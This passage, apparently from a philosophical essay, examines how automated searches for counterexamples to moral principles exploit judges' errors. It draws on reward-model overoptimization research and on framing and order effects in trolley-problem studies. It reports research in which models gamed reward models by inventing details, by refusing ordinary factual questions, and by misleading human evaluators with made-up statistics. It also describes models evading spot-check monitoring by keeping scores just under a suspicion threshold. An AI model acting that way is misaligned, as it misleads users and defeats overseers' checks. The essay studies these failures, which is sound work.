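Other projects have built parts of such a system. *Case Repositories* (2023) proposes that experts, members of the public and language models assemble a collection of cases to guide the behaviour of AI systems, much as precedents guide a court. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), experts discussed a few seed cases and named the dimensions that mattered, a language model varied the cases along those dimensions, and members of the public judged the results. As the loop requires, people judged cases that a model had written.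 But the aim was to find agreement on particular cases where agreement on principles is hard to reach, so there was no principle to refute and no reward for refuting one.

A counterexample to a moral principle needs an answer that is obvious to the judge and contradicts the principle. Programs that write moral dilemmas tend to look for other kinds of cases. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) generated 600 dilemmas that probe stated moral principles, using models told to "avoid an obviously correct answer". In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a model extracts dilemmas from texts and writes out the competing duties in a form that a logic solver can check. The solver can show that nobody could fulfil both duties, but not which one should give way.

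*Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019) uses data from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that asked people whom a self-driving car should spare and collected roughly forty million decisions from more than two hundred countries. A program generated the dilemmas from a fixed set of factors, without using earlier answers to decide which dilemmas to show next.

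## Why stronger search turns up more of the judge's mistakes

Nobody has yet published results from running the whole loop against moral principles, but we can work out part of what it would return by arithmetic alone.

Take a principle that is true, so that it has no genuine counterexamples, and a judge who wrongly rejects it on only one case in 1,000. Assume that his errors are independent, meaning that a mistake on one case makes a mistake on the next neither more nor less likely. The chance of at least one rejection in N cases is then

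1 − 0.999^N,

which is 2% after 20 cases, 63% after 1,000 and over 99.99% after 10,000. A philosopher who tries 20 cases of her own will probably conclude, correctly, that the principle stands. A program that tries 10,000 will come back with about ten rejections, each of which looks like a refutation. The judge was equally reliable both times.

Most written principles are probably false somewhere, so suppose that 1% of the 10,000 cases are genuine counterexamples. The judge catches 90% of these and wrongly rejects the principle on 5% of the rest. He makes 90 sound rejections (90% of 100) and 495 mistaken ones (5% of 9,900), so only 15% of his rejections are sound. Doctors who screen for a rare disease have the same problem, because a small error rate produces many false alarms when nearly everyone is well.

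The 585 rejections are weak evidence that the principle is false. The same judge would have rejected a true principle about 500 times. If we knew that his error rate was exactly 5%, we could detect the difference, but if we knew only that it was between 4% and 6%, we would expect him to reject a true principle 400 to 600 times.

Trying more cases at random doesn't change the 15% share of rejections that are sound. With 100,000 cases, the judge makes 900 sound rejections and 4,950 spurious ones. Feedback can raise or lower the share, because it filters out most of the judge's random errors but keeps most of those he repeats, and it can also lose genuine counterexamples. Suppose the program writes one variant of each of the 585 rejected cases, and that the variants of the 90 genuine counterexamples are also genuine. The judge rejects the principle on 81 of those 90 variants. His verdicts on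 the other 495 depend on why he went wrong before. If his mistakes were slips, such as misreading a word, he makes new ones at the usual 5% and rejects the principle on about 25, so the sound share rises to 77%. If they came from something the variants inherit, such as a gory description that sways him nine times in ten, he rejects it on about 446 and the share stays at 15%. If, in addition, half of the genuine counterexamples stop being counterexamples when the program alters the story, the share falls to about 8%.

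### Keeping the strongest case

A searcher with hundreds of rejections usually wants the most damaging ones, so let rejections come in degrees. The strength S of a rejection might be how sure the judge is, or how many members of a panel reject the principle. Write it as

S = F + B,

where F is real fault (how badly the principle goes wrong on the case) and B is bias (how far morally irrelevant features push the judge towards rejection). The program writes n cases and keeps the one with the highest S. It has no way of seeing F and B separately.

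Suppose that the real fault F and the bias B are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) prove in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that the two then contribute to the winning score, on average, in proportion to their variances, which here are 1 and 0.25. Real fault therefore makes up 80% of the average winning score and bias 20%, whether the program tries ten cases or ten million. The winner of ten has an average real fault of 1.4 and an average bias of 0.3, and the winner of 10,000 has 3.4 and 0.9. The harder search returns a more biased case, but also one that exposes a much worse fault in the principle. A philosopher who knew that her judges worked like this should search as hard as she could.

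That advice depends on the shape of the bias. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values are rare but far more common than in a normal distribution. Wealth has a heavy tail, but height doesn't, since nobody is a hundred times taller than average. The table gives the value that one case in n exceeds. The heavy-tailed bias follows Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled to have the same standard deviation as the normal bias, 0.5.

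| Cases tried (n) | Real fault, normal | Bias, normal | Bias, heavy-tailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| 10,000 | 3.7 | 1.9 | 6.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 29.8 |

After 100 cases, heavy-tailed and light-tailed bias are hard to tell apart. After a million, if the bias is heavy-tailed, the case with the highest score almost certainly has an enormous bias and an ordinary amount of real fault. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then as we demand higher and higher scores, the average true value of what we select falls back to the average of everything we started with, even though the scores keep improving. If the error is independent and light-tailed, the average true value instead grows without limit.

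Light tails are not enough if the errors depend on the true value, as Kwa and colleagues show with a small example that can be adapted to moral cases. Suppose a judge is exactly right about grave faults but errs in both directions on small ones. His errors there are normally distributed, average zero, and are spread more widely than the real faults. If we select hard enough for strong rejections from this judge, the selected cases will have little or no real fault, because only his errors produce the highest scores.

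The growth also requires that there always be a worse fault left to find. If the principle is true, F is zero everywhere, so the winning score is entirely bias at every n, whatever the tails of the bias. If the principle is false but its worst counterexample is only moderately bad, any increase in the winning score after the program finds that case comes from bias. The danger of a strong search therefore depends on how extreme the judge's errors can get and how much real fault there is to find.

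Actual verdicts are often a plain yes or no, so the score is capped at unanimous rejection of the principle. Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded score prevents the runaway version of the problem. But once a hard search has found 40 cases where the whole panel rejects the principle, the score can't rank them, and the share that are genuine refutations again depends on base rates.

### Goodhart's law in reward models

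AI developers ran into this problem when they began to train language models on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The developers then train the language model to get high scores from the reward model. Because the reward model only approximates people's judgment, this training can also favor answers that it scores too high. This is an example of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

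Gao and colleagues wanted to measure how much damage this does, and for that they needed to know the right answer. They let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people and called its score the gold reward. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, which served to train and validate smaller reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The researchers then optimized against the small models, either with reinforcement learning or by sampling n answers and keeping the one with the highest score. As optimization continued, the small model's score kept rising, while the gold reward rose at first and then fell. For best-of-n selection the gold reward followed

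R(d) = d(α − βd),

where d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's usual ones (it is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n). The constants α and β depend on the size of the small reward model and the amount of data behind it. The gold reward peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance it is back where it started. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000 and then used it to predict what would happen up to n = 60,000, which it did well.

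Independent, normally distributed noise can't produce such a decline, because under the 80–20 split the gold reward always rises with the proxy. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to a different effect. For example, a reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. A moral judge could go wrong in the same way. How much a victim suffers usually indicates how wrong an act is, but a program that keeps adding suffering to get more rejections will eventually reach cases where it doesn't.

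Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly found none, so they suspect that the decline comes from errors that depend on the true value, as with the erratic judge above. They note that better search methods might still find some. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall in quality, as judged by GPT-4, for methods that train the language model directly on the preferences, without a separate reward model.

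More human judgments help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show that the best attainable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence the optimizer is allowed. Their formula closely fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons. If K is large enough not to limit the gain, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises it by only about 40%. They also recommend letting K grow with the logarithm of M. For best-of-n selection, K is roughly log n, so the number of candidates should grow at most roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. However, their model assumes that errors in the comparisons are random. If the people making the comparisons share a bias, a reward model trained on a million of them will learn that bias very accurately.

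Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, notes that a scorer who gives every answer the same number of extra points still ranks them correctly, so the error doesn't change which of n answers is selected as best. For counterexamples, this holds only when we rank cases by strength. A judge who is slightly too harsh about everything will still pick out the worst case, but he will also reject some acceptable verdicts, and a search that counts rejections will include those mistakes.

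### When one bias is blocked

If gory descriptions sway judges, forbidding them may lead the program to exploit another bias instead, as a result from May 2026 suggests. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, optimized a small Llama model against a reward model and subtracted points for length, which reward models tend to overvalue. The answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident in tone. The model's accuracy fell on open-ended trivia questions and didn't change on a multiple-choice test. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed where they were before training, so the penalty caused the shift. The researchers' explanation is that length and confidence are correlated in the answers that reward models score highly, so when length was penalized, optimization increased confidence instead.

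They also prove that checking a repaired reward model on the original set of answers can't show whether the repair removed a bias or moved it elsewhere. Both kinds of repair can get identical scores on those answers, even if the checker knows the true quality of every answer. The difference appears only in the answers that the language model produces after optimizing against the repaired reward model. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published repair methods and found that none came with the evidence needed to tell the two apart. Similarly, someone who makes moral judges less sensitive to gore would have to run the search again and examine the new top-scoring cases, because a good score on the old cases wouldn't show whether the bias was gone.

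The bias an optimizer exploits depends on the judge. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained language models against two reward models matched for accuracy, one built on Qwen and one on Llama. Neither could recognise a false statement. The Qwen reward model gave higher scores to confident, specific answers, and the Llama one to displays of diligence. The researchers then asked the trained models about 300 studies, laws, towns and other things that don't exist. Models trained against the Qwen reward model invented details in 97% to 100% of their answers, up from 83% and 95% before this training. Those trained against the Llama one did so in only 17% and 30%, but they left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look the answer up.

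The models didn't learn every available trick. Both reward models scored answers that went along with a user's mistaken suggestion about as highly as answers that didn't, and flattery didn't increase. In a search for moral counterexamples, we should likewise expect a program to exploit only those biases that produce more rejections than a genuine fault would.

In these experiments true quality levelled off without falling much, unlike in the earlier work. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a penalty for straying far from the original model. They measured true quality as the average score from two larger reward models, whose preferences a language model from another company matched about 85% of the time. Still, between 41% and 66% of the gain in scores from the reward models being optimised was not matched by a gain in true quality.

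Formatting, such as bulleted lists, accounted for about a third of the unearned gain when the researchers trained a Qwen model against the Qwen reward model, but for none of it when they only picked the best of up to 256 answers. So when a program learns to write cases, the number tried for each one kept may understate the search pressure.

### People as the target

All of these experiments found mistakes in reward models, and people may not make the same ones. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, wrote pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature, such as jargon or vagueness, and had both models and people choose between them. The models disagreed with the majority of people in 39.4% of comparisons. Language models acting as judges preferred the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people preferred it about half the time. But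 the reward models' preference for lists largely matched people's.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether optimizing against a proxy makes people worse judges. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method described above.) In one task, a language model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, or word fragments, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people with experience of reading and answering questions, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests. Both tasks had known right answers, and the evaluators earned more for correct judgments.

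The reward came from a proxy for human approval, not from the evaluators themselves. After training, the models were hardly more accurate, but people approved of their answers more often. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, a reward model made for the task raised the rate at which people accepted the wrong answer from 41.0% to 65.1%. With a general reward model trained on votes from a public chatbot comparison site, the rate rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. In the programming task, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

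The evaluators did not put in less effort with the trained models. They used the full three minutes both times on the reading task, and those judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work. When the researchers trained the models on correctness instead of the proxy, their wrong answers misled people far less often, so the faulty reward seems responsible. The trained models had become better at backing wrong answers with invented statistics, selective quotation and consistent arguments. Their faulty programs were harder to read and sometimes passed every test the evaluators wrote.

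The models were small, the programming result rests on ten people and barely reaches statistical significance (p = 0.049), and three minutes is not long for a passage of that length. I would not expect the 24-point rise to reappear in another setting. But it matters for moral cases that exploiting weaknesses learned from a proxy also worked on people who had played no part in the optimization.

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan showed something similar without text in 2020, in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*. They fitted a neural network to records of people's choices in simple games, trained a second program to steer the network's choices, and then had that program play against real people. In one game, players repeatedly chose between two options while the program controlled when each gave a reward. The program had to assign both options the same number of rewards, but it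 still steered players towards the option the researchers had picked.

Programs can also change people's opinions on questions that have no answer key. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. Debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of major international competitions moved the ratings by 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human persuader, depending on the group of persuaders. In another experiment, the AI raised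 more than three times as much for Save the Children as professional fundraisers did.

Some of the people who changed their minds may have had good reason to, and the researchers did not check, so the results don't show how often the AI misled people. The AI's advantage also seems to have come mostly from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had spent about eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them chat with the AI and see what it would have said in their place. A moral case is usually a single paragraph, which leaves little room for that kind of advantage. But these systems followed a persuasion strategy chosen in advance, and nobody had them write thousands of openings and keep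 the ones that worked.

### How far the analogy holds

A judge of moral cases has an important advantage over Wen and colleagues' evaluators, who had to check answers against a passage they barely had time to read. Whatever a thought experiment stipulates is true of the case, so the judge has nothing to check it against. If the story says that the drug will save five people, it will. Invented statistics and selective quotation therefore can't mislead the judge. A convoluted story can still hide a detail, as the beetroot stains showed, but a word limit and a few questions about the facts would prevent much of that. This removes much of the worry, probably the part that accounts for the largest effects in the experiments.

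A case can mislead even if everything in it is true. Real rewards steered the players in Dezfouli's game, and the players saw every one they received. Whoever writes a case can likewise steer the judge by choosing which facts to mention, what to put first and what to leave to the imagination. Socrates never said that the mad friend would hurt anyone, but left his listeners to imagine it.

A more philosophical objection is that there may be no gold reward in ethics. Gao and colleagues could say that their reward model was mistaken because they had decided in advance what counted as correct. On some views, what is right depends at least partly on what people would judge to be right, which makes it less clear what a mistaken verdict would be. The simplest such view holds that whatever a judge says is correct, so every rejection refutes the principle. That view has a problem when the same judge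 gives different answers to two descriptions of one situation. More careful versions appeal to the verdicts people would give if they were informed, calm and attentive, much like Rawls's considered judgments. A program that is rewarded for any rejection gets no extra reward for finding cases that people judge in that state, and it may well find more rejections among cases that they don't. The objection therefore changes what counts as a judge's mistake without making the search less able to find one.

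The strongest reason for optimism is that a refutation needs only one good case. A company that deploys a chatbot cares about the average quality of its answers, so a fall in the gold reward is a problem for it. A philosopher with 90 genuine counterexamples among 585 rejections needs to find only one of them. She can spend an hour on each of the most promising candidates, which nobody could do for all 10,000 cases. On this view, a stronger search is nearly always an improvement, and the difficulty is sorting the results.

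But sorting takes judgment too. If the philosopher gives the 585 cases to a second judge who has the same error rates but makes independent mistakes, about 77% of the rejections that judge confirms will be correct. If the second judge shares the first one's biases, the confirmed rejections may be no more reliable than the original 585. The philosopher may be misled too, because the program selected these cases for their effect on people. Wen and colleagues make the same point about developers who hope to notice misleading answers by reading a few of them. If the principle is true, there are no real counterexamples to find.

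For now, the time people take to judge cases partly limits how many of their mistakes a search can find. At a minute each, 10,000 verdicts take one person about 170 hours, so a program that has to ask people is unlikely to test enough cases to expose many errors. This limit disappears once a language model replaces the human judge.

A model could judge most cases while people check some of them. Wang and colleagues tried a similar scheme, in which the more trusted reward models replaced the ordinary one for a fraction of answers and penalized the language model for unearned points. They held the expected penalty constant, so rarer checks carried heavier penalties. Checking 20% of answers with mild penalties worked better than checking 2% with severe ones, which was barely better than no checks. Random checks were as efficient as targeted ones and harder to evade. When the researchers checked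 only answers whose scores exceeded a fixed threshold for suspicion, slightly more answers than expected fell just below that threshold.

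## How wording and order change moral verdicts

In the arithmetic above, the judge's bias was an assumption. One real source of bias, which psychologists have measured for more than forty years, is that people's verdicts depend on how a case is presented. A framing effect is a change in verdict caused by describing the same situation differently. An order effect is a change in verdict caused by the cases a judge has already read, even if the wording of the new case stays the same. Both matter for a search because the program writes the descriptions and may also control the order in which judges read them.

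### Two descriptions of one disease

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the standard example in 1981, and *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) reprints it in full. In it, the United States expects an unusual disease to kill 600 people, and participants choose between two programs. One group read the options in the first row of the table, and another group read those in the second.

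| Wording | Certain program | Gamble | Preferred the certain program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance that all 600 will be saved, 2/3 chance that nobody will | 72% |
| Deaths | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody will die, 2/3 chance that all 600 will | 22% |

Saving 200 of 600 people means 400 die, so the certain program has the same result in both rows. The gamble also has the same odds in both. Yet support for the certain program was 50 percentage points lower in the second group.

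One principle says that when two programs would save equally many people on average, we should choose the one without risk. Under the first wording, 28% of people go against it, and under the second, 78% do. If a majority decides, people reject this principle under the second wording and the opposite principle, that we should gamble, under the first. A search program that can choose the wording could therefore return a majority rejection of either principle.

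Tversky and Kahneman asked people which program they favored, which is not quite the same as asking what is right. Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, used moral dilemmas in which one set of people or another would die. Half the participants read a "Kill" wording and half a "Save" wording, with identical outcomes. One dilemma was the trolley problem known as Switch, in which a runaway trolley is heading for five workmen and a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Demaree-Cotton (2014) reports in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* that people agreed with pulling the lever more often when the question described it as saving the five than when it described it as killing the one.

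The two descriptions may not mean quite the same thing. The psychologist David Mandel suggests that people may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400. On that reading, the certain program is better under the first description than under the second, and people were right to change their preference. If Mandel is right, the two groups were judging different situations, like the readers who imagine different things about Socrates's mad friend. Their verdicts then wouldn't count against a principle about exactly 200 survivors. Someone who counted them as rejections of that principle would be making a mistake, though the judges wouldn't be.

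It can also be unclear whether rewording a case changes the case itself. Demaree-Cotton's survey of experiments includes a story about a man who can save a group of people by shooting one of them. The man is called Jim in one version and "you" in the other. Among people without philosophical training, 53% said that Jim was obliged to shoot, and 19% said that they themselves would be. Among philosophers, the figures were 9% for Jim and 36% for themselves. Some writers count this as a framing effect, but Demaree-Cotton doubts it, because readers know a good deal about their own motives, feelings and abilities and nothing about Jim's, and some of that may be morally relevant. In either case, when searching for counterexamples, wording that produces rejections from one panel may have the opposite effect on another.

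### Which case comes first

Trolley problems often come in pairs. In Push, the only way to save the five is to push a heavy man into the trolley's path so his body stops it. Most people think pushing him is wrong, although many of them accept turning the trolley in Switch.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave pairs of cases like these to professional philosophers, other academics and non-academics, and varied the order. By Demaree-Cotton's count, 70% of participants rated the two killings as equally good or bad when they read a Push-type case first, compared with 54% when they read a Switch-type case first. The order effect was about the same size in all three groups.

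Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement of the Famous "Doctrine of the Double Effect"*, a blog post about the study, explains that order mainly changes verdicts on Switch because verdicts on Push are firmer. People who read Push first call it wrong, and then tend to call Switch wrong too. People who read Switch first accept turning the trolley, but they don't then decide that pushing is fine.

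In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tested whether philosophers' verdicts are less biased when they know the cases well or take more time. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 academics from other fields. Everyone rated Switch and one other case, either Push or Drop, from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), with 4 as neutral. In Drop, a lever opens a trapdoor and drops the man in front of the trolley. The researchers asked a random half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides, other versions of the case and other ways of describing it, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering.

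| Case | Average rating when read first | Average rating when read second | Size of order effect (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |

The last column gives Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. On average, people rated the act in Switch slightly good when they read it first and slightly bad when they read it second, a difference of a full point.

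Asking people to reflect roughly doubled the median time they spent on the first case, from 49 seconds to 98. It also lowered the share who rated the two cases the same, from 54% to 39%. But it did not reduce the order effect. Philosophers were no less susceptible to it than other academics, and the study was large enough to detect even a small advantage.

The order effect was also no smaller among philosophers who said they already knew about trolley problems (77% of the philosophers), had held a stable opinion on them beforehand (40%) or had expertise in them (20%). If anything, it was larger among professors who specialized in ethics. Of these, 26% rated the two cases the same when Switch came first and 56% when it came second, compared with 42% and 52% of the other philosophers. That difference could easily be chance, since the test for it gave p = 0.06 and was one of many. The subgroups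 were also small enough that the study could have missed a modest benefit from expertise.

The same participants then read versions of the disease problem. Among philosophers, 79% preferred the gamble when the first version was about deaths, compared with 32% when it was about lives saved. The figures for the other academics were 83% and 43%. When participants read a second version with the opposite wording, their answers shifted towards those they had given to the first. Schwitzgebel and Cushman take this as evidence against Mandel's explanation, because the words still had the same meaning and should have had the same effect. According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, later work has confirmed their findings about philosophers.

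Order may affect people's principles as well as their verdicts. At the end of the 2012 study, participants said whether they accepted the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a foreseen side effect. The doctrine would explain why Push is worse than Switch. Among philosophers, 62% of those who had read Switch first accepted it, compared with 46% of those who had read Push first. When the researchers also arranged a second pair of cases to encourage or discourage such distinctions, the figures were 70% and 28%. They conclude that some philosophers chose a principle to justify verdicts that the order had produced.

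In 2015 the effect on the doctrine did not appear, as 59% of philosophers accepted it when Switch came first and 62% when it came second. Only 66 of them had taken part under conditions close to those of the first study, too few to show whether the original result was a fluke. If the original effect was real, it would be a problem for reflective equilibrium and for a loop that repairs the principle after each rejection. A judge whose principle has been adjusted to fit verdicts produced by the order of the cases will find that the principle and the verdicts agree, and may take this as support for the principle.

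Order also affects verdicts on the Loop case, a famous counterexample that Judith Jarvis Thomson introduced in 1985. In Loop, the side track curves back to the main line, so the trolley would still reach the five if the one man's body didn't stop it. Turning the trolley therefore uses him as a means. If turning it is permissible, then it is false that we may never kill one person as a means of saving several. Demaree-Cotton's survey includes a 2012 experiment by Matthew Liao and colleagues in which 34% of people who had just read Switch denied that turning the trolley in Loop was permissible, compared with 56% of those who had just read Push. Most people therefore supported the counterexample when they had just read Switch, but not when they had just read Push.

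Philosophers usually learn about Loop after Switch. In a comment on Schwitzgebel's post, the philosopher Mike Otsuka repeats his earlier suggestion that the profession's widely shared verdict on Loop could be an artifact of this order. He had presented Push and then a variant of Loop to undergraduates who had not yet heard of Switch, and most of those who gave an opinion called both acts impermissible. A show of hands in a lecture is weak evidence, but it agrees with the experiment.

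### How unreliable this makes a verdict

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argued in 2008 that framing effects undermine moral intuitions in general. His target was moral intuitionism, the view that some moral beliefs are justified without support from other beliefs. Demaree-Cotton reports the argument in five steps, which in paraphrase are:

1. Suppose we form moral intuitions under conditions that make them unreliable, and we should realise this. Then we need support from other beliefs before we are justified in holding them.
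2. Wherever framing can alter an intuition, that intuition is unreliable.
3. Framing can alter people's moral intuitions under a wide range of conditions.
4. We should realise that it can.
5. So across that range, a moral intuition needs support from other beliefs to be justified.

The argument needs no answer key, because it relies only on the inconsistency between verdicts on the same situation.

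Demaree-Cotton accepts the first step but disputes the second and third. Intuition, like a thermometer, can be reliable even if it is occasionally wrong, so the question is how often a different description would have changed a person's verdict. She estimates this from the difference between two groups' verdicts. In an experiment by Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron, a man sells a car that he knows has a serious defect and lies about it. Some participants read the story first with a stranger as the buyer and then with a friend, and others read it in the opposite order. In the first group, 88% judged lying to the friend to be worse, compared with 66% in the second. From this 22-point gap, Demaree-Cotton infers a 22% chance that the order determined a given person's verdict and a 78% chance that it made no difference.

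Demaree-Cotton did the same for all the suitable experiments she knew of. She excluded the disease problem and Petrinovich and O'Neill's study because they asked people what they would choose, and she doubts that such answers reveal moral beliefs. Among the comparisons that showed a significant effect, the gaps ranged from 4 to 40 points, and on average about 80% of verdicts would have stayed the same. Sinnott-Armstrong had suggested that a belief is unjustified if its chance of being wrong is as high as 45%. Demaree-Cotton concludes that he hasn't shown that framing effects make error anywhere near that likely.

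McDonald and colleagues, who include Sinnott-Armstrong, object that the gap between two groups shows only the net change in verdicts, not the chance that one person's verdict depends on the frame, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. In the car story, 88% and 66% are compatible with 22% of people changing their verdict, but also with 46%, if 34% would change one way and 12% the other. The 80% figure is therefore the largest share of verdicts that could have stayed the same, given those results. It also doesn't measure how many verdicts are correct, since people can give the same wrong answer under both descriptions.

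The gaps do set a minimum error rate. If there is a right answer, everyone whose verdict changes is wrong under one of the two descriptions. A gap of 20 points therefore means that at least 10% of verdicts are mistaken, assuming the two descriptions are equally common. A 10% error rate might be low enough for an everyday moral belief to count as justified, which is all Demaree-Cotton needs to show. It is high for a judge who screens thousands of cases, since a 5% error rate made most of the rejections spurious in the last section's example.

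McDonald and colleagues also carried out a larger review of 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants in total, that compared positive wordings such as lives saved with negative ones such as lives lost. When different people read the two wordings, the average effect was d = 0.50. Small studies with weak results were missing from the literature, probably because journals and researchers tend not to publish them. A standard correction for this, adding 93 hypothetical studies, reduced the average to 0.22. On a yes-or-no question where opinion is evenly divided overall, an effect of 0.50 means that about 61% say yes under one wording and 39% under the other. An effect of 0.22 means about 55% and 45%.

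The corrected figure is small, but philosophers disagree about whether effects of that size matter. Joshua May argues that framing effects change only a minority of moral judgments, and only slightly, so they don't undermine moral belief. McDonald, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?*, reply that the effects would still be a problem even if his estimates were right. One reason, given in the 2021 review, is that the amount of error we can tolerate depends on what is at stake, and moral mistakes can have serious consequences.

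A more general reason to trust moral verdicts is that trivial features of people's surroundings, such as a hot coffee in the hand or a dirty desk, may not shift judgments as dramatically as psychologists once thought. A post on The Experimental Philosophy Blog argues that we should now understand framing on the assumption that these priming effects are not real, and that framing effects therefore no longer look like one example among many of how easily people's minds change. McDonald and colleagues likewise cite a review which found that bad smells and similar irritations influence moral judgments less than many psychologists had claimed.

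This is reassuring about people in general, but less so for a search. A program that sends cases to judges over the internet can't control the smell in the room, but it does control the wording and often the order of the cases, and there is much better evidence that these affect verdicts.

### Why a small average effect is little comfort

The average effect measures how much an ordinary change of wording sways people. A program rewarded for rejections keeps the wording that sways them most, so the variation in effects matters more. McDonald and colleagues found that the effects vary a lot, with an estimated standard deviation of the true effects of about 0.32 before the correction for unpublished studies. If the effects of different wordings are normally distributed with this spread around the corrected average of 0.22, the strongest of 10 wordings will have an effect of about 0.7 on average,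 and the strongest of 100 about 1.0, which is enough to turn a 29% minority into a 71% majority.

This estimate is rough and probably too high. Some of the variation comes from differences between participants and procedures, which the program can't choose. It also has to identify the strongest wording from a limited number of verdicts, so it will sometimes pick one that did well by chance. But effects of this size do occur. Converted to the same scale, Tversky and Kahneman's original result is about 1.2, and the philosophers' preferences in the 2015 study give about 1.1.

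A program could also combine several effects. If four features of a presentation each had an independent 20% chance of determining a verdict, the chance that at least one did so would be 59%. Demaree-Cotton discusses this possibility for moral judgments outside the laboratory and says that nobody had yet studied how several frames work together. They might reinforce one another or partly cancel out. A program wouldn't need a theory of how they interact, since it would keep the combinations that worked.

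The wording of the question can also affect verdicts. O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010), in *Wording effects in moral judgments*, asked people about 15 short stories using one of four adjectives. Participants were more willing to call an act "wrong" or "inappropriate" than "forbidden" or "blameworthy". The differences were small, and they aren't purely a framing effect, because the words differ in meaning. Still, a program that could choose the adjective for each case could use that choice to raise its score slightly. Fixing the question before the search starts easily prevents this. Order effects are almost as easy to deal with, by giving each judge a single case or by shuffling the cases, although shuffling only turns a systematic error into a random one.

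A program can only use wording and order effects that exist. If the most slanted description of a case changes 3% of verdicts, trying a million descriptions won't change 30%. Some verdicts hardly change at all. In a small study by Alex Wiegmann, Yasmina Okan and Jonas Nagel, with 25 people in each group, the share who said that a man should not act in Push was 76% when the cases came in the more favorable order and 80% in the less favorable one. For Switch, the share rose from 32% to 68%. Demaree-Cotton points to research outside ethics in which framing effects shrink or disappear when people have strong opinions or a personal stake. She expects the same for everyday moral questions, and cites Russ Shafer-Landau's claim that no change of wording would alter his belief that it is wrong to torture and humiliate a child.

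A search for counterexamples to a rule against torturing children would therefore have little success if it varied only the wording. But most principles that philosophers dispute also apply to cases like Switch, on which people's verdicts are less settled. A program that tries many cases as well as many wordings will find more rejections among these cases, and that feedback will lead it to write more of them. Someone could ask the judges how sure they are and discard hesitant verdicts, much as Rawls admitted only considered judgments. That might help, but in the 2015 study, philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion about trolley problems were no less affected by the order than the rest.

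## Salience and conspicuousness in judgments about helping strangers

A writer can change the situation in a case, as well as its wording, in ways that seem morally irrelevant, for instance by moving a person in need out of sight. Salience is how strongly a feature of a case, such as that person's need, draws the judge's attention. Philosophers have argued about salience mostly when debating whether well-off people must give money to save strangers' lives.

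### Singer's pond and Unger's envelope

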